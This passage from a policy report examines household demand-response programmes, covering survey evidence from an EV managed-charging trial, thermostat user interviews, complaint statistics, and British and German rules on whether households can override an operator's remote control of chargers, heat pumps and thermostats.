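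NESO also asked about specific barriers to taking part, and 13%, about 900 people, said they had been anxious that the car would not be charged on time. Only 180 people were negative about the trial as a whole. Even if all 180 were among the anxious, the other 720 gave the trial a neutral or positive rating. The general question therefore did not pick up the worry of at least four in five of the drivers concerned about their ready-by time, the limit that mattered most.

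Drivers may feel anxious even when the car is charged on time. The trial was designed not to change drivers' charging schedules, so NESO expected no effect on charge levels or ready-by times. A few written comments describe failures. One driver's charger kept overheating and missing its target, and another's lost its connection for six days, but the trial's software may have been unrelated to either problem. Asking drivers how often their car was short of charge at the time they set would have produced nearly 7,000 answers about actual breaches.

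Some drivers did not know which software controlled charging. Of 374 people who described other barriers in their own words, 23 mentioned problems with their provider's app. One had apps from the trial, the energy company E.ON and Volkswagen, and could not tell which would override the others. More drivers were probably confused than the comments suggest, because people had to raise the problem unprompted. If a driver sets a 07:00 deadline in the car's app while the charging company's app still has 09:00, the car can be ready two hours late while the charging company's records show that it was on time.

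Satisfaction had been higher in the winter trial a few months earlier. NESO's *CrowdFlex Availability Winter Trial 2024/25* (2025) reports 4,896 survey replies, also a 36% response rate, of which 87% were positive and 1% negative. Among people who answered both surveys, 25% rated the summer trial lower than the winter one and 13% rated it higher. The change of season may explain some of this, as may the stricter summer terms, which required a plug-in session to last six hours to count instead of three. Drivers who quit between the surveys are missing from this comparison, so satisfaction probably fell more among all the drivers who started.

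### What drivers thought of being asked to wait

About a third of the summer respondents, 2,227 people, had received messages asking them to accept a later ready-by time. Half found the messages positive, 36% were neutral and 13% negative. Some who liked them said the messages were a useful reminder to plug in, or made them more confident that the car would be ready in the morning.

Of the 290 who disliked the requests, 84 said they clashed with their routines. One had been asked to wait until 10 a.m. on a day with a school run. Another 51 objected to the number of messages, which some called "pushy" or "distressing".

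A technical shortcut caused some of the annoyance. OVO based its requests on each driver's average ready-by time, but could update that average only once during the trial. Drivers who had already agreed to a later time could therefore get the same request again, and 27 said this happened. One reported moving the time by as much as OVO asked, or more, without always receiving the reward offered.

NESO also asked which requests drivers would prefer in future, and 57% chose being asked to plug in by a certain time, while 55% chose being asked to charge that night. Fewer chose moving the ready-by time back (36%) or being asked not to charge (29%). This fits the trial, in which drivers turned down about three-quarters of the requests for a later ready-by time.

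### Thermostat users who never saw the notices

Interviews can show why people did or didn't act, although the groups are small. Olivine gave researchers at the University of California, Davis the names of 17 people from its thermostat tests, and nine took part. *Load Flexibility* (Sanguinetti, Alston-Stepnitz and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of these interviews, with users of the first thermostat brand.

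None of them remembered seeing the notice on the thermostat or in the app that a test was running, although they had read the emails announcing the tests. Some vaguely recalled a pop-up asking them to confirm a temperature change. They may therefore have overridden test events without knowing it. Bourg and colleagues report that users of the second brand did see notices, but only in the app.

The thermostats had a savings setting from 1 to 5, where a higher number allowed larger changes in temperature. Olivine's email told participants to choose at least 3. In the interviews, nobody could remember their setting or clearly understood what the numbers did. Once the interviewers explained it, one person who had been uncomfortable said they would have chosen a lower number, which might have reduced their overrides. Another, who had also overridden often, wanted a higher one. The settings in these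 homes mostly reflected the emailed instruction, although in a log they look like limits the users chose. A log showing that the software kept to them is therefore weak evidence that it respected what people wanted.

Some people also avoided the controls because they were afraid of spoiling the research. "I'm very cautious about what buttons I press," one residential participant told the interviewers. Override rates from field tests may therefore be lower than they would be if participants felt free to touch the thermostat.

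Participants can also report effects that did not happen. Sanguinetti and colleagues interviewed a heat pump owner who thought the house had been slower to warm up on test mornings, but the company running the test said it had not. This and the answers to Guidehouse's placebo survey in Colorado suggest that reports of discomfort need a comparison with ordinary days.

Confusion about who is in control grows when a household joins several programmes. Lee-Babineaux and Korb's *Fragmented, Not Broken* draws on interviews held in late 2025 with 19 American homeowners, each enrolled in at least two programmes. The researchers worked with Uplight, which sells software for such programmes, and recruited people who were still enrolled, so the sample leans towards satisfied participants.

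Participants were often unsure whether the utility, the device's manufacturer or they themselves had made a change. In one home, one programme used the thermostat to cool the house in advance while another drained the battery. The house became uncomfortable, and no stored energy was left when electricity was expensive. Both programmes could have kept to their own limits, in which case neither operator's records would show a problem.

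Seven of the 19 thought of their programmes as a single arrangement and were very satisfied, even when they couldn't tell which programme was making the changes. When programmes clashed, people usually dropped the most annoying one and kept the rest. A company that runs several programmes could therefore lose a household from its thermostat programme and still count it as a customer.

### Asking at the moment of the change

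Interviews depend on memory. To try to avoid this, Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024) at Northeastern University sent residents a very short questionnaire on their phones within minutes of someone adjusting the thermostat. They also sent it at random times so that they could compare the two sets of answers. Their study, *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, covered 20 homes in Massachusetts and Colorado in autumn 2023.

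The researchers collected 528 responses, of which 220 gave a reason for something the person had done in the past hour. In 118 of those (54%), the person was too hot or too cold. About 47% acted at least partly for another reason, such as the weather outside, a daily routine or another member of the household, and only one response mentioned money.

These percentages do not apply directly to demand response. The study covered ordinary days in mild weather, and the reasons also concerned windows, clothing and fans. On a hot afternoon with a raised setpoint, discomfort would presumably explain a larger share of the changes. But the results support the suspicion that override logs include changes made for everyday reasons as well as objections to the programme.

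Answers about other people in the home raise a separate problem, because a thermostat holds one temperature for everyone. Software can keep to a limit of 78°F that suits the account holder and still leave another resident too hot. Whether that is a breach depends on whose limit counts, and enrolment forms normally record only one person's agreement.

Researchers have also used this method during demand response events, which is close to the test that the large randomised experiments lacked. *Enhancing Participation in Residential Demand Response* (Nambiar, Rosenberg and colleagues) describes studies in five flats in a Californian senior housing centre and three houses in rural Alaska. The researchers texted residents questions about their comfort on most event days and some ordinary days, while sensors recorded the indoor temperature. Eight homes are far too few to estimate a rate, but an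 operator with thousands could send the same questions to a random sample at little cost.

### Owners who did not know their charger was smart

Since June 2022, new home electric car chargers sold in Britain have had to have smart functions, including a preset schedule that avoids peak hours. The government's energy department, DESNZ, commissioned an evaluation of these rules, with interviews and focus groups completed in 2023. According to the resulting *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* (2024), household drivers were more likely to ignore the smart functions than to override them.

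Some smart charger owners did not know they had one. One asked the interviewer whether "smart" meant that the charger had an app. Others set a schedule once and never returned to it. No participant reported that an outside cause, such as a lost connection, had disrupted their charging. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who don't know that a charger can delay charging are unlikely to recognise a delay.

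An older DG Cities survey for the government, *Do you know how clever a smart electric vehicle charger can be?*, suggested that overrides were common. In it, 26% of respondents never overrode their charging schedule, while more than half did so up to half of the time. The two findings are compatible if the survey mostly describes people who had a schedule and knew about it. Neither finding shows how often an outside operator broke a limit.

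### What British complaint figures leave out

Complaint records can include problems that researchers didn't ask about. In Britain, the Energy Ombudsman settles disputes that households and energy suppliers cannot resolve themselves. It accepted 46,532 cases between January and June 2026, 16% more than in the same months of 2025 (Energy Ombudsman, 2026).

The Ombudsman's summary of those cases gives separate figures for billing, customer service, smart meters and standard meters, but not for smart tariffs, managed charging, remote control of heating or battery schemes. The four types it lists cover 36,418 cases, which leaves 10,114, or 22%, without a description. There was a similar gap earlier, in the Energy Ombudsman's *EO Complaints Data Q2 2024*, where the category "Other" made up 21% of cases.

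A complaint from a driver whose car was not ready could be in that remainder. But the Ombudsman might record a billing dispute if the software charged the car at an expensive hour, or a customer service dispute if the supplier never replied to the driver's emails. These totals cannot be used to calculate a complaint rate per enrolled home, and they would not show a rise in complaints about managed charging.

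Complaints made directly to suppliers have a similar problem. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, has published them as a rate per 100,000 customer accounts. Suppose a supplier has 5 million accounts and receives 50,000 complaints a quarter, a rate of 1,000. It controls car charging for 50,000 of those customers, and in one quarter 2% of them complain that their cars were charged late. Those 1,000 extra complaints would raise the published rate only to 1,020, although the rate for this one problem among customers with managed charging would be 2,000. That increase would be hard to notice, especially as complaints were falling overall. DESNZ's *Fairer, faster redress in the energy market* (2026) reports that the rate fell 15% between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025.

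Ofgem already separates out complaints about the Feed-In Tariff, which pays households for electricity they generate. Since August 2025, its *Customer service data* has excluded these complaints from the general figures and charted them per Feed-In Tariff account. Doing the same for managed charging would give the complaint rate per enrolled home. In July 2026, Ofgem and the Ombudsman set out how they would act together on emerging problems (Ofgem, 2026), but they can spot a problem of this kind early only if someone labels the cases.

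Even with labels, complaint records would miss most one-off failures. A household normally has to complain to the supplier first and can go to the Ombudsman after eight weeks, which the government plans to cut to six. In the first half of 2026, suppliers correctly told customers about this right in only 53% of cases. Few drivers would pursue a complaint for that long because their car wasn't charged one morning. The Ombudsman deals with energy suppliers, so a driver whose dispute is with a charger manufacturer or a car company may have nowhere obvious to take it. Its cases are therefore likely to include long billing disputes but very few single failures, such as a home that got too hot one afternoon.

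Advice services hear from people earlier, but they also sort problems by product. Citizens Advice's *Low Carbon Home Upgrades Data Insights Report* (2026) analyses what people told the charity in 2025 about heat pumps, solar panels, batteries and insulation. It covers buying and living with the equipment, not remote control by a company. The charity notes that people typically get in touch when something has gone wrong, so its records cannot show how many customers had no trouble.

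### Why the surveys look better than the programmes may be

Surveys of current participants miss the people who have left, who are the most likely to be unhappy. According to Parks Associates, nearly two in five American households that ever joined a thermostat programme have left. The research was produced with a company that sells such programmes, but the result is easier to believe because it is unflattering to that company.

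Suppose 1,000 households join a programme and 390 leave, 130 of them because they were uncomfortable. The operator surveys only the 610 that stay, 30 of which are unhappy. A fifth of the unhappy households and 37% of the rest reply, so the overall response rate is 36%.

| Group | Unhappy | Total | Share unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households that replied | 6 | 221 | 2.7% |
| Households still enrolled | 30 | 610 | 4.9% |
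| Households that ever joined | 160 | 1,000 | 16% |

The survey result in this example is about the same as CrowdFlex's, but the true share of unhappy households is six times as high. The numbers of unhappy people are invented, and the real gap could be much smaller, since most people who leave may simply have moved house or changed supplier. Unhappy customers may also be keener than others to answer a survey, which would raise the share of unhappy households it finds. A higher response rate would not fix the error caused by leaving out people who have left, because the survey only reaches members.

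Surveys of trial participants also leave out people who never joined. In the CrowdFlex survey, the 556 respondents with little trust in technology (8% of the sample) had much worse experiences than the others. Such people are probably more common among drivers who turned the trial down.

People also don't notice some failures. If a car is at 70% instead of 80% at 07:00 and the driver goes five miles, the software has broken the limit but done no harm, so leaving the case out of a survey hardly matters to the driver. The omission matters more when people notice the effect but blame something else, like the woman in Greeley who paid for an air-conditioner repair, because they have no reason to complain about remote control. Operators could reduce this undercounting by sending every household a short record of each event, with the time, the change made and who made it.

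### Older, ill and poorer households

The CrowdFlex survey is large enough to compare groups of drivers. It included 656 people who said they were struggling financially and 2,068 from households where someone had a long-term health condition. Both groups had more worries than other respondents.

| Answer | Financially insecure | Health condition in the household |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about the cost of plugging in at peak times | 28% (18%) | 24% (17%) |
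| Worried about the battery's range | 41% (28%) | 34% (27%) |
| Had no other means of transport | 24% (13%) | 22% (10%) |

The worries did not always lead to a worse opinion of the trial. Households with a health condition were slightly more positive than average. Among households that received the ready-by messages, 8% of those with a condition disliked them, compared with 16% of those without. Older households were a little less positive, at 75% against 81%. Their main difficulty was that they drove too little to need frequent charging.

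The last row of the table matters most for broken limits. Even if managed charging left every group short of charge equally often, financially insecure drivers would be harmed more, because they are nearly twice as likely to have no other way to get to work or to a hospital appointment. The survey doesn't show whether the groups were left short equally often, because NESO's results don't count late cars for any group.

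The survey also provides little evidence about people who are poor by national standards. All the respondents had an electric car, 70% were men, and the typical household income was between £50,000 and £90,000, compared with a national median of £36,700. The health category is also broad, covering any condition that lasts a year or more. A few written comments came from people whose illness or disability, in some cases involving a wheelchair, made it physically hard to plug in their car, which was the only thing the trial paid them to do.

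There is less evidence about thermostats. In Olivine's tests, Bourg and colleagues found no significant difference between the responses of thermostats in low-income or heavily polluted areas and those elsewhere, but they could make this comparison only for the second brand. Similar response rates would not show that people were equally comfortable, because poorer households may put up with more discomfort for the money.

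In the study of the Californian senior housing centre, four of the seven residents were over 65, and all five households rented. Four households ranked comfort first, and all five ranked control over the thermostat second. Residents blamed their discomfort partly on poor insulation, which tenants usually can't fix. They would feel the same 3°F adjustment sooner than people in a well-insulated house, because a leaky flat warms up faster once the cooling stops.

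Nambiar and colleagues also found that households were less willing to take part when they thought the controls were too complex. Sanguinetti and colleagues interviewed an 84-year-old whose heat pump system shifted its running times for the grid. The customer did not want the app that the company was developing for the system, which had no other way to override the changes.

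## Rules, contracts and software that protect or remove the override

Whether a household can cancel an outside company's command depends first on the device. If the thermostat's software lets the operator disable the override, the operator can stop the household from cancelling a command, even if the contract promises an override. Contracts and laws determine whether the operator is allowed to do this, and what the household loses by refusing a command.

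### Two thermostats with opposite rules

The two thermostat brands in Olivine's Californian trials divide control between household and operator in nearly opposite ways, as a comparison by Bourg and colleagues shows:

| Decision | First brand | Second brand |
|---|---|---|
| Which homes to adjust, and for how long | Operator | Operator |
| How many degrees to change | Household's preference settings | Operator |
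| Whether and how much to precool | Household's preference settings | Operator |
| Whether to block overrides | Not possible | Operator |
| Whether to reject all commands with a permanent hold | Household | Not possible |

On the second brand, the operator's software can turn on the block with a setting in the event it sends to the manufacturer's servers. This requires no home visit or action by the household. Olivine left the block off in all 54 events, so the trials provide no evidence of how people react to it. ecobee's thermostats have a similar setting.

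The first brand's permanent hold protects households better than an override, because they refuse once instead of at every event. But people can also switch it on without meaning to refuse anything. The first brand's thermostats rejected more commands than the second's, and Bourg and colleagues consider the hold a plausible reason, though cooler weather may also have contributed. Olivine responded by emailing participants instructions and a video on setting up their thermostats to accept commands. That was reasonable for volunteers in a trial, but in a commercial programme the same email could persuade people to give up their most effective way of refusing.

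The second brand's thermostats rejected commands only when they were not in cooling mode. Owners could cancel one event at a time, but to refuse for longer they had to keep the air conditioning off or leave the programme. If an operator also blocked overrides, households would not be able to use the thermostat to make a room cooler during an event.

### A standard with an override button

Device standards can make the override harder to remove. CTA-2045, which the US Consumer Technology Association first published in 2013, defines a port on an appliance for a plug-in module that receives a utility's signals. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit whose members are mostly utilities, helped to write requirements for appliances that use the standard. EPRI's *Performance Test Results* (2017) describes the override as a required feature. The override does nothing for the grid,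 but EPRI wants it included so that consumers are in control and more of them join programmes.

EPRI tested one Emerson thermostat with a real air conditioner in climate chambers at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The chambers simulated a house on a summer day in the south-eastern United States, at 82 to 87°F outside, with the thermostat set to 72°F. An ordinary request to cut load raised the setpoint by 4°F and kept the air conditioner off for a little over two hours. A "critical peak" message raised it by 8°F and kept the air conditioner off for 5 hours and 40 minutes, until the room reached about 81°F.

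The team then sent a second critical peak message. Thirteen minutes later, with the room at 75°F, someone opened the chamber door and pressed the override button on the thermostat. The air conditioner started immediately, the screen showed that the user had overridden the event, and the thermostat notified the operator.

The operator therefore learned of the refusal but could not block it. The button was also on the device itself. An override that exists only in an app may depend on the same servers that sent the command, so a server failure could remove the override when someone needs it.

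EPRI tested only one device, in a laboratory, and did not test whether the button cancels CTA-2045's separate message for grid emergencies. Washington State and Oregon require new electric storage water heaters to have this kind of port, but that requirement does not determine what a utility's programme may do through it.

### What a contract can take back

Programme terms usually limit the operator's commands. The Sacramento utility's thermostat programme allows up to 60 hours of control a year, and the Colorado programme for home batteries allows up to 180 hours. Ontario's Peak Perks limits the temperature adjustment to two degrees.

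Managed charging comes closer to guaranteeing a result, because the software plans to have the car ready by a time the driver sets. But many drivers never enter a time, so the operator in effect sets the limit it is supposed to keep.

Contracts can also penalise refusals without forbidding them, as the car-charging trials and Xcel's terms did. A programme can truthfully advertise that members may cancel any event, even if those who regularly do so lose their payment or membership. Bourg and colleagues suspect that utilities' messages during grid emergencies also discourage refusals, but they had no thermostat data from those events to check.

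Contracts that remove the override altogether tend to do so through an emergency clause, as in the Colorado lockout. Such a clause has no downside for the operator in ordinary years, and a household that has overridden events for several summers has little reason to suspect it exists.

### Britain's law on car chargers

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require most new car chargers that companies have sold for private homes and workplaces in Great Britain since 30 June 2022 to let their owners override any demand response service. The chargers must also come with preset charging hours outside the busy periods, which are 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays, and owners must be able to change, remove or override those hours. A charger sold with a demand response agreement can omit the preset hours but must still allow the override.

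Suppose a driver with a 7 kW charger gets home at 18:00 and has to leave again at 21:00. If the preset charging hours start at 22:00, the car gets no charge unless the driver overrides them, in which case it gets 21 kWh.

The rules also require that a charger can still charge a car after losing its network connection. Chargers must wait for a random period of up to ten minutes before they start, so that thousands don't switch on at the same second, but the owner can cancel the wait.

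The regulations leave several gaps. They give the right to override demand response to the "owner", whom they distinguish elsewhere from an "end-user" who isn't the owner, so a tenant using a landlord's charger may have no guaranteed right to override. They also don't limit what an override may cost, so an operator can still withhold a payment from someone who overrides. They have no rule about ready-by times. They apply to chargers, so they don't cover a company that controls charging through the car's own internet connection, as Smartcar's customers can.

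The rules apply when a product is sold, so it is less clear that anyone would have broken them if a manufacturer removed the override in a software update two years later.

### Checking whether chargers comply

Most of the evidence on compliance comes from manufacturers' public statements. Researchers evaluating the regulations for DESNZ reviewed the published descriptions of 308 charger models from 66 manufacturers. Of the models released in the second half of 2022, only 28% advertised all the required features, excluding the security rules that took effect later. Of those released in the first three months of 2023, 94% did (64 of 68 models).

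That is quick progress, but the researchers did not test the chargers. They list features such as off-peak hours, the random delay and charging without a network, but they do not list the override of demand response separately. The 94% is therefore weak evidence that overrides work.

Installed chargers complied with the law less often than the figure for new models suggests. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which enforces the regulations, had let some sellers keep selling non-compliant chargers for a limited period. Most retailers relied on the manufacturer's declaration without checking the products. Of 36 people interviewed in the industry, 24 thought the regulations needed more precise wording.

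OPSS also commissioned the testing firm TÜV SÜD to work out how an inspector could check each rule. According to TÜV SÜD's *A Study on Developing Options for Assessing Compliance* (2025), the override of demand response is one of the harder rules to check. An inspector can see a button on a screen, but can't tell whether it works without a live event to cancel. To get one, the inspector has to sign up to a suitable tariff, or persuade the manufacturer or an operator to send a signal to the charger.

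TÜV SÜD tried its methods in 2022 on two chargers that manufacturers had volunteered. Neither had working demand response, so the testers could not test the override. In the draft paperwork for one charger, the stated basis for compliance was its support for a common communications protocol. But the testers saw no demand response messages and could not find the model on the protocol's list of certified products.

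Both chargers were unfinished, so the results are weak evidence about chargers on sale in 2026. They are better evidence about enforcement. A charger with a broken override could pass a document inspection, and the fault might go unnoticed until a driver needed the car.

The government created the right to override, but it also wanted consumers not to use it. In DESNZ's description of the evaluation's method, one outcome the regulations should lead to is that consumers "do not override smart settings". That makes sense for a policy meant to move charging away from busy hours, but a low override rate would count as success even if owners simply couldn't find the button.

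### A licence for companies that control homes

Britain plans to regulate companies that control household devices, as well as the devices themselves. The government set out its timetable in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), published in August. It intended to put the regulations before Parliament in autumn 2026, open licence applications in March 2027 and require a licence from March 2028. Until that requirement takes effect, companies can control household devices without a licence.

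The licence will cover electric cars and their chargers, heat pumps and other electric heating, and home batteries. Some duties fall on the company that has the contract with the household, and others on the company that sends the signals, which may be a different one. Ofgem's *Load control consumer protection guidance* (2026) explains what the first kind of company has to do. Ofgem uses "must" for mandatory behaviour and "should" for behaviour it strongly encourages:

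| What the company does | Ofgem's word |
|---|---|
| Obtains explicit permission to control the device | Must |
| Explains the extent of its control and the practical effects | Must |
| Helps customers who need to change their preferences after joining | Must |
| Offers a way to override its commands | Should |
| Makes sure customers can rely on the override if control malfunctions | Should |
| Watches for customers who become vulnerable | Should |

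The permission rule would prohibit control that a household never agreed to, which some Texans believed had happened to them. The override has weaker protection. Ofgem advises companies to explain it clearly "if the option is provided", which allows for services without an override.

The 2021 regulations require car chargers to have an override on the device. For a heat pump, a guaranteed override would have to come from the contract or from new appliance regulations, which will require smart functions in electric heating from 31 December 2027.

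The guidance is also advisory, so Ofgem can enforce only the licence. Its main condition for consumers is a general duty to treat them fairly, which includes giving them accurate and sufficient information. A company that locked thermostats without warning would probably breach that duty, but one that had clearly disclosed the lock might not.

Companies must make certain terms clear to customers. The government's examples are charges, contract length, exit rights, rewards and what happens if the customer signs up the same device with another firm. They do not include the largest adjustment a company can make or the customer's right to override it, so a customer could receive a compliant summary and still have to look elsewhere for those limits.

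Another condition, which may turn out to be more useful to drivers, requires companies that send commands to check first for harmful effects on devices and the electricity system. Of the 25 organisations that responded, 14 agreed with the wording and 6 disagreed, mostly because they found the phrase "unintended or adverse consequences" too broad. The government replied that it expects companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable risks and won't hold them responsible for things they can't control. A default ready-by time later than most people leave for work is a foreseeable risk, so a regulator could reasonably ask about it.

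The government also proposes to exempt companies from licensing if they control devices for the customer's benefit and do not provide services to grid operators or wholesale electricity traders. An app that only finds the cheapest hours on the customer's own tariff would not need a licence, while an aggregator that sells its customers' flexibility would. Licensing would therefore start close to the point where a company begins to earn money from breaking users' limits. Customers of exempt firms would still face software faults, and only general consumer law would protect them.

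How strict the system will be in its first years is uncertain. Ofgem announced in *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026) that it will grant a licence automatically if it hasn't processed an application within nine months. Operators won't have to stop their services because of a backlog, but some could hold a licence before anyone has finished examining how they treat customers. Ofgem will also excuse electricity suppliers from certain conditions where their supply licences already protect customers.

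Households should at least find it easier to complain. The government plans to have the Energy Ombudsman handle disputes with all these licensed companies, including those that don't sell electricity. That would help a driver whose charging app didn't charge the car on time.

### Where the law itself removes the override

Germany's approach is nearly the reverse of Britain's. Since January 2024, local grid companies have been able to reduce the power of newly installed heat pumps, home chargers, air conditioners and batteries that draw more than 4.2 kW, if the local network is in danger of overloading, and the household can't refuse. In return, the household pays lower grid fees, and the grid company can't reject or delay the connection for lack of local capacity.

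Households have no override, but the grid company must generally leave each device at least 4.2 kW. A 7 kW charger slowed to 4.2 kW for two hours delivers 5.6 kWh less, which takes another 48 minutes to make up. Even if the slowdown lasted from 22:00 to 07:00, the car could take almost 38 kWh, more than the 22 kWh that OVO's drivers typically needed in a session. Many heat pumps in ordinary houses draw less than 4.2 kW anyway.

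A driver who plugs in at 05:00 and needs 14 kWh by 07:00 would get only 8.4 kWh under the German rule, and would be better off with a British override. For most other drivers, the German minimum may protect the ready-by time better than an override they have to remember to use.

In its draft building standards for 2008, the California Energy Commission proposed requiring new thermostats to contain a radio receiver for signals from utilities. Customers could have overridden the thermostat's response to high prices. In an emergency, however, the utility could have set the temperature, and customers could not have changed it until the emergency ended. The commission withdrew the proposal in January 2008 after a public outcry.

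The German rule sets a minimum, but the proposal put no limit on how far a utility could raise the temperature in an emergency. It would also have applied to people who had never joined a programme, because they lived in a new home or replaced an old thermostat. California's current specification leaves the adjustment to the occupant, and the device is now called an "occupant controlled smart thermostat".

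### Should an emergency end the right to refuse?

Overriding an event on an ordinary afternoon costs the operator a little money. When supply is about to run out, an override can harm people who had no say in it, because grid operators then cut power to one neighbourhood after another to prevent a wider collapse. Those neighbourhoods lose air conditioning completely, along with lifts and some medical equipment.

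In the Colorado lockout, blocking about 4,400 overrides kept nearly 10 megawatts off the grid, by the high estimate. That is enough for about 3,200 homes, assuming each uses 3 kW with its air conditioner running. On those figures, the lock kept 4,400 households that wanted a cooler house at around 79°F and spared 3,200 others a power cut of perhaps an hour. If the shortage was real and those megawatts made the difference, the lock probably did less harm than the power cuts would have.

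One objection is that the lock burdened only the customers who had volunteered to help. Few of Xcel's Colorado customers were in the programme, and the rest could still set their thermostats to 68°F that afternoon. A rule for everyone with a new device, as in Germany, or an emergency price for all customers shares the burden more fairly. A lock that applies only to volunteers needs their clear agreement, which Xcel could not show for many of its members.

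Heat is the more serious objection. A 79°F setting is safe for most adults but may not be for a frail person, or in a house where the air conditioner can't keep the temperature that low. The thermostat has no information about who is in the room, and a lock prevents the residents, who do know, from overriding it. Ofgem warns that load control may not suit people with certain health conditions, but an operator that checks at enrolment won't know about a baby born later or a relative who comes to stay.

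Locks may also be less useful in extreme heat. In Olivine's trials, events saved more power as the weather got hotter, but the savings shrank above 110°F. Bourg and colleagues think this is because the air conditioners had to run during the event even at the raised setpoint. The trials had few homes and few such days, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. If it does, blocking overrides would save less power on the days when blocking them is most dangerous.

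A lock can also drive members away. If 10% of Xcel's 22,190 members had left in response, each taking away a saving of 0.7 kW, the programme would lose about 1.6 megawatts in every later event. After six or seven events, the total loss would match the lock's gain. The lock could still be worthwhile, because a megawatt is worth far more during a shortage than on a normal afternoon, but the programme would also be smaller in the next emergency. EPRI requires an override because it encourages people to join, which suggests that utilities take this risk seriously.

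The override also protects residents from the operator's mistakes, such as a wrong temperature or a missing end time in an emergency command. Residents can cancel a mistaken command at the thermostat, but without an override they have to wait for the operator to notice the error.

British law leaves some doubt about whether an operator could block car-charging overrides in an emergency. Under the 2021 regulations, a charger must refuse an override that could create "a risk to the health or safety of persons", and a blackout is plainly such a risk. But TÜV SÜD reads the rule as covering the charger's electrical safety, and links it to a failsafe mode in a voluntary British specification that the owner can't override. TÜV SÜD's reading is more natural, because the rule concerns how the manufacturer configures the charger, and a charger can't assess the state of the national grid.

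Much of this disagreement depends on whether people would accept an emergency clause if an operator asked them directly. An operator could find out by offering the clause separately at enrolment, with a maximum temperature, a maximum number of hours and a higher payment. If few accepted, existing members probably had not understood what they had agreed to. The operator could also keep the override and charge a high price for electricity during emergencies, as the Sacramento utility does with its special tariff. A household with a sick child could then keep the house cool, but the high price would burden the poorest households most.
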